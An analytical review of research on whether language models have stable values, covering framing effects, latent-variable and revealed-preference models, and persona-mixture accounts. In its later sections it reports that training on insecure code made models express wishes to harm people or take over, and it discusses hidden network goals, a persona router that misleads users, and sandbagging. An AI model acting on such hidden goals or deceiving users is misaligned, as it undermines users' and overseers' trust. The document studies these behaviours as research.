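Didenko and colleagues replaced self-description with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, to place models on scales such as obedience against personal freedom. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the temperature sometimes moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. That order was more stable than most questionnaires have produced, which suggests that comparisons between models can be steadier than any single model's score.

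However, the design does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the models tend to choose the second option. The options always appeared in the same order, and the answer that raised the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it from the wording. A model with this habit would score high in every topic and language. The researchers say that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its details. They also have not compared the scores with behaviour outside the scenarios.

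### Other ways to read an answer

Perhaps the questions are adequate but researchers record the answers badly. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scoring answers to 206 World Values Survey questions, using open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The three measures were the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the whole written answer, and how often the model chose each option in ten sampled replies. The probability of the whole written answer was the steadiest measure, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones. But all three measures gave different results when the researchers changed the prompt style, the order of the options or their labels. For some models, more than half of the answers changed when the researchers read the probability of "A" without the preceding space that the model normally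 produces.

Shen and colleagues also asked the models to rate actions that fit each value. For the importance of family, one scenario involved a spouse who wants elderly parents to move in, and the model rated both agreeing and looking for an assisted-living facility. This is a weaker check than Contreras's because the ratings are themselves answers to questions. The correlation between stated values and ratings was still low, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, whichever scoring method they used.

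Longer replies don't clearly solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied five families of small open models using 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should reveal a health condition. They inferred each model's values separately from its short decisions and from long replies, in which the model had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important values first. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Values inferred from five arguments also differed from those inferred from 10 or 20, which agreed better with each other. Post-training helped modestly.

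Part of this mismatch is probably measurement error. GPT-4o labeled the arguments with values from a list of 301, and a model may order its arguments by what reads well as much as by what it would act on. But the replies were open-ended, so answer options could not have caused the inconsistency, and changing the number of arguments was enough to change the apparent values.

### Flips outside the questionnaire

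Flaws in questionnaires can't explain instability in tasks that don't use questionnaires. The models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested judged ordinary family quarrels, with no rating scales or items about a human body, and moving the instructions still changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. The forum's five verdict categories may have suited the models poorly, but they stayed the same when the instructions moved.

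The explanation also doesn't account for why a model's self-description should differ from its conduct when the items describe its own habits. Contreras proposes that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match the description. If so, rewriting the items again would achieve little, and researchers would have to infer values from what models do. Models' behaviour does seem to differ in ways that can be measured. Contreras's human raters and the three model judges correlated at 0.63 in their ratings of how guarded the models were, but the models' own answers about guardedness predicted neither set of ratings.

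## The explanation that values exist but prompts distort them

On this explanation, a model ranks the options the same way however the question is worded, but the wording affects how that ranking becomes an answer. Anyone who worked out the effect of each wording could correct for it and recover the ranking.

### One ranking, several thresholds

The usual way to make this precise is a latent-variable model, which infers an unobserved quantity from the pattern of many observed answers. Smolin and Wilder use the form

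$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer to prompt $j$, with 1 meaning "yes", and $z$ is the hidden quantity, between 0 and 1. The bias toward "yes" that the prompt adds is $\alpha_j$, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely answers to that prompt follow $z$. "Yes" is the more likely answer when $z$ is above the threshold $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(-\alpha_j/\beta_j)$, where $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts a number back to the scale from 0 to 1.

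Smolin and Wilder use $z$ for the strength of a belief. For a value, $z$ could stand for how strongly the model favours one option in a dilemma, with 0.5 as a tie. Suppose that in the expenses case the model favours telling the manager the truth with $z = 0.6$, that $\beta$ is always 2, and that $\alpha$ is 1 when the honest option comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. The thresholds are then 0.38 and 0.68, on either side of 0.6. The model recommends honesty 86% of the time when the honest option comes first and 33% when it comes second, although $z$ is the same in both cases.

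| Invented dilemma | $z$ for the honest option | Honest answers, option first | Honest answers, option second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a safety fault | 0.9 | over 99% | 95% |
| Tell the manager about the dinner | 0.6 | 86% | 33% |
| Reveal a surprise party | 0.2 | 15% | 1% |

Only the middle dilemma flips, and the three dilemmas rank the same way in both orders. So the explanation predicts that flips will be most common where a model is nearly undecided, and that answers in one format will predict which cases get more "yes" answers in another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit the first prediction, since verdicts flipped most on posts where identical runs gave different verdicts.

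If $\beta_j$ were zero for every prompt, the answers would depend only on the prompts, which is the explanation that the model has no values. The two explanations are therefore ends of a scale, and researchers can measure where a model falls on it.

### Patients, werewolves and experiments

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula to nine models, including three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and whether one condition of a survey experiment would produce a higher average result than the other. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case.

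Three prompts asked how likely the event was. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and twelve of those also gave a rule for when to say yes. The rule might be to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another prompt, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. Someone who cares only about the expected result would use the same 20% threshold in all three.

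Smolin and Wilder estimated each prompt's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the likelihood answers alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score, concordance, is the share of case pairs that the predictions rank correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

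The fitted thresholds show the distortion directly. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions, however the prompt expressed them. Those of Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further off, by amounts that varied with the framing. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing, though Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this. Even in the weaker models, answers in all three framings rose with the same $z$, though noisily, so a framing effect doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a belief.

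Shared evidence could produce much of this agreement even if no single belief lay behind the model's answers. An elderly patient with diabetes looks more likely to have kidney disease however the question is worded, so a model with sixteen separate habits of reacting to age and diabetes would still give sixteen correlated answers. To rule this out, researchers need answers that vary together while the patient stays the same.

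### When the reasoning changes the belief

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case before giving a probability. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model generate five pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer.

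They also drew 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. Answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted the other answers after that piece better, sometimes much better, than they predicted answers after a different piece. So something that differed between runs linked the answers, and it can't have been the patient's age, which was the same in every run of a case. It may have just been the written reasoning, which was in the model's context each time it answered. Predictions across different pieces of reasoning still beat chance, so runs of the same model also had a good deal in common.

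The "half" applies only to variation within a case. A model could put one patient at 70% to 75% and another at 5% to 10%. Its reasoning could account for half of the variation within each range, and the model would still distinguish the two patients.

If values behave in the same way, the picture of one fixed ranking plus noise is too simple. A model that reasons about the expenses case might focus on the friend's job in one run and on the firm's money in another, and end up with a different $z$ each time. Averaging those runs would give the mean of several rankings, which might not match the ranking in any one run. That would partly support Chalmers's suggestion that a model's desires belong to a conversation. A researcher who wanted to predict what a model will do in one conversation would do better to question it within that conversation.

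### Whether such a model could fit anything

A critic can object that a hidden quantity with a separate adjustment for each prompt will fit any behavior. Smolin and Wilder accept this if the adjustments are unrestricted. For example, the number 0.1011 could store a model's answers to four prompts in its four decimal digits without being a belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of the point. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns what it wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that maximises a reward acts just like one that minimises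 the opposite reward, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

The latent-variable formula has the same weakness. Replacing $z$ with $1-z$ and $\beta_j$ with $-\beta_j$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so a model that recommends honesty could favour honesty, or it could favour deceit and answer in reverse.

Smolin and Wilder exclude the reversed reading by assumption. They require every $\beta_j$ to be positive and set the scale of $z$ so that it equals the average probability the model reports. These restrictions also sharply limit what the formula can fit. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form 8,192 patterns. Without noise, a single $z$ with fixed thresholds could produce only 14 of them, because raising $z$ turns the answers to "yes" one at a time in a fixed order. Noise makes the other patterns possible, but the formula gives most of them a low probability. Smolin and Wilder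 tried loosening the restrictions by adding a second hidden quantity or by letting the curves bend more freely, but the predictions hardly improved.

They also tested framings that the formula had never seen. They fitted it to two of the three ways of stating the decision rule and predicted answers to the third, using

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

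where $\tau_j$ is the threshold implied by the prompt, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all framings. Nothing in this version can adapt to the new framing. For the most capable models the AUC was still close to 1, even when the subject was new as well. Predictions for weaker models became much worse, so with those models researchers have to see what a framing does before they can correct for it.

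This answers the objection for capable models and this kind of decision. But the restrictions are still assumptions, and the assumption that $\beta$ is positive can be false. In Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, models judged whether people or AI had written German texts. Their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, although their internal activity separated the two kinds well.

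### What a version for values would need

Smolin and Wilder's $z$ is a belief about a fact. Twelve of their thirteen decision prompts specified what the model should aim for or when it should act, so the results are almost no evidence of what a model would favour without such instructions.

A version for values would first have to separate what a model wants from what it expects. A model that recommends lying for the friend might care little about honesty, or might think that the manager will never find out. The researcher would also need something to fix the scale and direction of $z$. A reported probability does this for beliefs, and the facts offer a further check. Smolin and Wilder confirmed that capable models' decisions held little information about the true outcome beyond what $z$ contained. No equivalent fact exists about how much honesty should count. A separate $z$ for each dilemma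 would only give a list of preferences. To find evidence of a value, the researcher would need a few weights, on honesty, loyalty and so on, that predict $z$ in dilemmas the researcher hadn't used to estimate them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, addressed the first of these problems. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases, asked for the probability of illness in one conversation, and in another asked the model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. From the two sets of answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The estimated weights accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, compared with 24% to 60% for the weights that models stated when asked directly. The gap is large, although the comparison favours the estimated weights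 because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to those same decisions.

They then added the model's own probability estimate to the decision prompt. The models became more decisive and their implied costs changed substantially, although the addition shouldn't affect a model that already has the estimate and weighs the costs consistently. The prompt may have changed how heavily the model weighed each kind of error, or only its threshold for deferring. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why the decisions alone can't show which. Cost estimates from one prompt also poorly predicted behaviour under the other. When the researchers supplied the correct probability instead, predictions that kept the original costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75.

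### Moral dilemmas with the frame measured

The closest existing test for values comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, judged 20 moral dilemmas about matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Huang first had the models rate how acceptable each of the two courses was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The difference between the ratings gives a stance $\theta$ from −1 to 1. The chance of choosing the course that does more good overall, even if it breaks a moral rule, is then

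$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $m$ is how far the frame pushes the answer, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. It is the same idea as Smolin and Wilder's formula, with $\pm m/s$ as the prompt's lean and $1/s$ as the slope.

The ratings were fairly steady. Switching between equivalent rating forms moved a model's stance by 0.10 to 0.21 on the two-point scale. Yes-or-no questions, however, could produce very large framing effects. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course and, separately, whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the largest possible pull. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position as the second option for the other 0.21.

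The pull was strongest in dilemmas where a model's stance was near zero and almost vanished where the stance was firm, as the explanation predicts. A low flip rate can therefore mislead. Judged by flip rate alone, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash would look equally good. The word "yes" or "no" hardly affected GPT-5.4 mini, although 17 of its 18 scored dilemmas were near ties. Gemini 3 Flash had only three near ties, and the fit attributed its apparent steadiness to two large pulls in opposite directions.

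Huang also let models say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found the same clear decision in 97.5% of replies. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the rated stances, and correlated equally well with yes-or-no answers averaged over opposite forms of the question. The same stance on each dilemma therefore appears in ratings, free text and averaged yes-or-no answers, which is good evidence that the format does not create the judgment.

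Some of this agreement could come from the dilemmas. Most models ranked them in a similar order, and a model that only repeated the common opinion would also be consistent. Gemini 3 Flash is more informative because it ordered the dilemmas differently from the other models and did so consistently across the rating forms. The dilemmas are also well known, so models may have learned answers to them in training.

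Balancing the questions doesn't remove every distortion. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias in an ordinary approve-or-oppose test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. When he rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, which could be due to chance. The size of a distortion can therefore depend on how researchers test for it.

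### Weights that models only partly report

Huang estimated a separate stance for each dilemma. Freedman and Toni's test was harder in one respect, because one set of weights had to fit choices across hundreds of problems. Those weights predicted 80.4% of new choices but matched the models' stated reasons only 61.0% of the time.

The 80.4% is an average over quite different models. The figure was between 82% and 89% for GPT-5-mini, depending on the subject and whether it used extended reasoning, and about 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B. Freedman and Toni also replaced one of the drug attributes with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border. Models named it as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases, and the fitted weights identified it as decisive in under 2%. The weights therefore reflected the attributes' meaning, at least roughly, which a rule based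 on position would not do.

Near-ties explain some of the mismatch between stated and inferred reasons. When two attributes influenced the choice almost equally, the model's stated reason differed from the inferred one 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated. Asking about reasons is another prompt that adds its own noise, and a small error can swap two attributes that are almost tied. The mismatches that remain when one attribute dominates suggest that models also misreport some clear priorities, which fits the poor self-descriptions Contreras found in 25 models.

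Freedman and Toni also tried a less direct way of asking. In a new conversation, the model scored how decisive each attribute was, and a simple sum of the scores implied a choice. Two implied choices for the same problem agreed 84% of the time, compared with 73% for direct choices. But the most common implied choice matched the fitted weights' prediction in only 74% of problems, compared with 87% for direct choices. A researcher who picked the prompt with the more consistent answers would therefore have had a worse guide to what the model chose.

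Because the prompts gave the models an objective, these results are better evidence for a steady structure behind variable answers than for a value.

### From preferences to advice and effort

If a prompt distorts a real ranking, the ranking should still influence what a model does when nobody asks about it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this on five unnamed leading models, with extended reasoning kept to a minimum. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, and its choices produced a ranking. The researchers then checked this ranking against the model's behaviour in separate conversations.

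| Compared with the preference ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct ranking of 36 recipients | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy when correct answers earn a donation | 0.64, 0.55 and −0.24; two models with no clear link |

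Choosing between two names and ordering 36 of them are quite different tasks, so the agreement between the first two methods is strong evidence that the format does not create the rankings. The models also ranked the recipients alphabetically almost perfectly when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences.

The match with donation advice is less surprising. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both by judging which organisation does more good. Its answers would then reflect a belief about effectiveness as much as a preference. The prompt for choosing between two recipients also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. The refusals are harder to explain as a repeated answer, because the models were declining to choose. In refusals involving the recipients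 they liked most, three of the models nearly always said that the choice was personal, but they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time for the recipients they liked least.

Models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. The choice of recipient had small and inconsistent effects on performance. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. Another model tended to do slightly better for less-preferred recipients.

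Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. They tested each model with its five favourite and five least favourite recipients on 53 general problems and 16 cybersecurity challenges, running each combination five times. With 1,325 runs per group on the general problems, chance alone could easily shift the difference between groups by a percentage point or two. An effect as small as the one on reading questions would have gone unnoticed, so the result rules out only large effects.

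Training may also reward models so strongly for completing tasks that a preference about charities has little effect on their effort. In the formula, $\beta$ would then be high for requests for advice and close to zero for effort. Slama and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that the rankings are learned associations too shallow to guide much behaviour. Their results can't distinguish between the two. The Institute's August 2026 summary adds that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

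Other work from 2026 also gives mixed evidence on how well the rankings predict behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence in an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes in seven models, but reported a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from direct questions, allowed for imperfect decision-making, and used the results to predict moves in the last round of economic games, where models did not need to plan ahead. The most consistent error concerned the model's own payoff, while accuracy for the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

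## The explanation that models simulate a mixture of personas

The latent-variable formula assumes that a single ranking underlies all of a model's answers. On the persona explanation, the model can simulate several characters, each with its own ranking, and the wording of a question influences which character answers. In the expenses case, a prompt that reads like a query to a compliance department might bring out a character who recommends honesty, while one that reads like a message to an old friend might bring out a character who puts loyalty first. The recommendation would change even though each character's ranking stayed the same.

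### From simulators to the Assistant

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed thinking of a model trained only to predict text as a simulator. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this simulator as an engine that can produce a vast range of characters to suit the context, from a knowledgeable physician to a Shakespearean villain. The characters can have goals and opinions, but the engine will just as readily produce characters with the opposite ones.

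*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The chatbot starts with a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far, rather than one part studied in advance, and each new sentence narrows the range. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions, in which a person asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, whereas a player who had settled on an object at the start would name the same one each time.

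In 2025, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reported that in a similar game, the models' secret targets shifted from turn to turn unless the researchers put the chosen target in the context. Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording the object in notes hidden from the player.

Twenty questions is limited evidence about a model's values. The secret object is an arbitrary choice made in one conversation, so the model can easily lose it if nothing records it, whereas a disposition built in by training is present in every conversation. A model could therefore fail at the game and still reliably rank honesty above loyalty. The game does show that a conversation can begin before the model has settled on any particular character, as the persona explanation requires.

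Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. They concluded that the simulator has no preferences of its own, and that a chatbot provoked into making threats by users hasn't revealed its true self, because it has none. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to models after post-training. In their persona selection model, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the chatbot does. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

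Their main evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. These behaviours require largely different skills, but someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. The broader effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was no sign of malice. Researchers also found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. In a more everyday example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

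All this is good evidence that networks organise much of their behaviour around characters. But most of it concerns how models change when developers train them. We need separate evidence on whether rewording a question can change the character without changing the network.

### The mixture as a formula

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat the next line of a dialogue as coming from an unknown speaker with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. For a limited number of personas, their formula becomes

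$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{prompt})$$

Here $P(k \mid \text{prompt})$ is the weight of persona $k$, the probability that this persona answers the prompt, and $P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{prompt})$ is the probability that persona $k$ gives a particular answer.

Suppose that persona A answers yes to a question 90% of the time and persona B 10% of the time. If a prompt gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model answers yes with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 66%. If a different wording reverses the weights, the probability falls to 34%. The model's usual answer changes from yes to no, although each persona would answer as before.

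The model's answers can vary even if the personas' weights never change. Suppose persona A always says yes and persona B always says no. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, two conversations that open with the same prompt will produce different answers 42% of the time, because a different persona may answer in each. Both personas are consistent, but a researcher who saw only the answers would find a model that answers inconsistently. Averaging the answers would show how often the model says yes, but the average would not describe either persona.

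Kang and colleagues point out that a short description leaves most facts about the speaker open. If a prompt says only that the speaker is a 40-year-old nurse, the model may produce a devoutly religious nurse in one run and a nurse who isn't devout in another. They don't regard this as an error, since both people could exist. To specify one speaker, a researcher has to supply much more, such as a long life story or samples of that person's conversation. By this standard, a survey question alone gives the model almost no information about who should answer it.

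### Persistence and copying

If a persona lasts through a conversation, its answers should go together. Suppose a researcher asks two related questions in one conversation, and A and B have the same chances of saying yes to each. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability that both answers are yes is

$$0.7 \times 0.9^2 + 0.3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.57$$

If the two answers were independent, the chance of getting the 66% answer both times would be $0.66^2$, or about 44%. A lasting persona would make answers within a conversation match more often than independent answers would.

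A model that copies its own earlier answer would produce the same pattern, because it reads its first answer before giving the second. For example, suppose a model with a single persona says yes 66% of the time. On the second question, it repeats its first answer 60% of the time and otherwise answers afresh. It will say yes twice in 57% of conversations and no twice in 25%, the same rates as the mixture. Repeating these two questions, however many times, could not distinguish the two models.

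Two questions are more informative when a consistent character would give them opposite answers. Someone who says yes to "Should I tell my manager the truth?" should say no to "Should I cover for my friend?", while a model that copies the word "yes" will contradict itself. This test catches only the simplest copying, because a model could also pass by reading its first answer, working out which side it took and staying on that side to be consistent. The same doubt applies to Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, in which the model could still see the written reasoning.

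The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because on the mixture account the text helps determine which persona is speaking. Once the text contains a yes, the probability that A is speaking rises from 70% to about 95%. A yes inserted by the researcher could have the same effect.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had gradually come to speak as a conscious being. A model of this kind produces each word using stored internal activity from every earlier word, as well as the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activity from the model's own turns, pushing it towards the pattern typical of the Assistant, and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a "language model" all ten times. Another model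 rated how strongly the replies to 12 further questions expressed the conscious character, on a scale from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.5 without the edit and 2.1 with it.

The visible words were the same, so copying them can't explain this difference. The stored activity evidently helped carry the persona from turn to turn. But the study tested one model with an extreme persona, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. The experiment also doesn't show that personas explain the matching answers in an ordinary survey.

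### Assigned characters in long conversations

Researchers can test how firmly a model holds a persona by assigning it one. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all since replaced. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's stories or 50 real people. In each role, the model had a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem, then answered a 40-item questionnaire on ten broad values.

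Their first measure was whether the characters kept the same ranking on each value when the conversation topic changed. If Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than another character after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about grammar. For the most stable model, a version of Mixtral, the average correlation between topics was 0.43 when it simulated Tolkien's characters and 0.50 when it simulated the real people. In human studies, the corresponding figures were 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. This comparison favors the models, because the human figures measure stability over years rather than across conversation topics.

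The second measure was whether a single respondent ranked the ten values in the same order after each conversation. Without an assigned character, Mixtral was much steadier by this measure, with a correlation of 0.84.

As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, the correlation for the order of the characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but each character's own ranking of the values stayed about as steady as before. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters had drifted towards the same profile, which probably explains the drop. They suspect that training models as assistants caused the drift.

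In the mixture formula, the assigned character's weight would have fallen and a default character's weight would have risen. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models kept to their assigned personas less well as dialogues went on, and that their replies became more like those of the same models without a persona. A more mundane explanation is that the instruction to play Gandalf loses influence as more text follows it. If so, the default returns because the instruction has weakened, and the studies reveal little about how strongly the Assistant attracts the model.

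*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can also drift away from the Assistant. In one experiment, which Beckmann and Butlin describe, a user kept asking Qwen 3 32B about its experience. The model's internal activity moved steadily away from the pattern typical of the Assistant, and it began to speak as a conscious being. When the researchers held its activity close to the Assistant's pattern, it stopped speaking this way.

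A persona's weight can change a lot during a conversation. But this drift took many turns of steady pressure, whereas most framing tests change a sentence or the order of the options.

### Why rewording might not change the persona

Post-training poses a problem for the persona explanation. Kang and colleagues argue that it gives a model a single voice, with a personality that hardly depends on the context any more. To test part of this, they compared base and chat versions of the same open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The base versions predicted human replies about as well as their own. The chat versions predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well, even though the researchers had told them to simulate a human user.

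If the prompt barely changes how much weight each persona has, it can't flip many answers by changing the persona. The explanation seems to fit base models best, but most of the models in framing tests were chat models. In Kovač and colleagues' study, every chat or instruction-tuned model ranked its values more steadily than its base version did. A narrower mixture of personas would produce this result, although base models are also worse at answering questionnaires.

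Some prompts could still bring out a different character. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva propose that the labels of a Reddit forum might suggest a stern judge of other people's quarrels. Relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" seems less likely to suggest a different speaker.

Marks and colleagues think some contradictions arise without a change of persona. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its reasoning concluded that this was correct, but its reply began by denying it, then apologised and reversed the answer. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the network poorly simulated a single Assistant that was both knowledgeable and inclined to say no. In the formula, the error is in $P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{prompt})$, because the prompt distorts the persona's answer without changing the persona.

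The formula can therefore incorporate the other explanations. Like an unrestricted latent-variable formula, it can also fit any data if the researcher adds enough personas. The personas explain the data only if there are few of them and each reappears on questions the researcher didn't use to identify it. For example, a "loyal friend" persona that appears in only one reworded dilemma describes the model's changed answer but doesn't explain it.

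### Values that survive a change of role

If values belonged entirely to personas, giving a model many different personas should produce many different values. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, assigned models many randomised personas and found less variety than this would predict. Some of the models' leanings persisted across personas, especially on avoiding harm and fairness.

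Part of this may be realistic, since most people care about harm and fairness, so a random sample of characters should too. A habit of favouring one end of the scale could also persist in every role.

The assigned roles may also have been shallow. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas, which they define as stable sets of dispositions that can recur in many contexts. They cite work in which the Assistant, told to play Voldemort, still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed much further into the character did not. If Lee and colleagues' prompts produced mostly shallow roles, then the values that persisted were the Assistant's, and role-play studies would be a poor guide to how varied the model's personas are.

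The personas may also have less structure of their own than the formula suggests. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with the questions in different orders. Yuan compared the overall trait scores with the pattern of correlations among a persona's answers. Randomising the order weakened the trait scores by 21%, but they stayed fairly stable when the order differed between the sets of answers. The correlation patterns lost 42% when the orders didn't match but recovered to 84% when they did, compared with 76% for the trait scores.

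Yuan concludes that the pattern depends on how the questions are arranged and isn't built into the persona. A character with settled attitudes should connect them in much the same way whichever question comes first. A persona's average scores can therefore be steady even if answering the questionnaire partly shapes how its attitudes connect. The result covers two personas in one older model, so it may not apply to the Assistant, which developers train far more heavily.

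### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals besides those of the characters it simulates. At one extreme, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional creature, the network is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and might one day stop. At the other extreme is the operating system view, in which the network runs the simulation and only the characters have goals.

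The router view falls between these. It holds that post-training teaches the network a simple way of choosing between personas. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch persona whenever a user seems bored, even though no persona aims to keep users talking. The network would then set each persona's weight, $P(k \mid \text{prompt})$, to serve the goal of engagement. A researcher who asked the chatbot about its values would see the answers change with the persona, and might miss that goal, which is the one lasting tendency in the system.

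A router can also mislead people even when no character is lying. In another of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. When the subject comes up, the network could switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Each character would pass a test of honesty, but the user would still be misled about what the model knows.

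One experiment suggests that preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a problem about dice, one of the tasks it liked best, and tails meant a dangerous request that it strongly disliked. The model then continued the person's message, including the result of the toss. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" a probability of 1%. The tendency to favour the preferred task held across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, while the base model typically gave the two results about equal probabilities.

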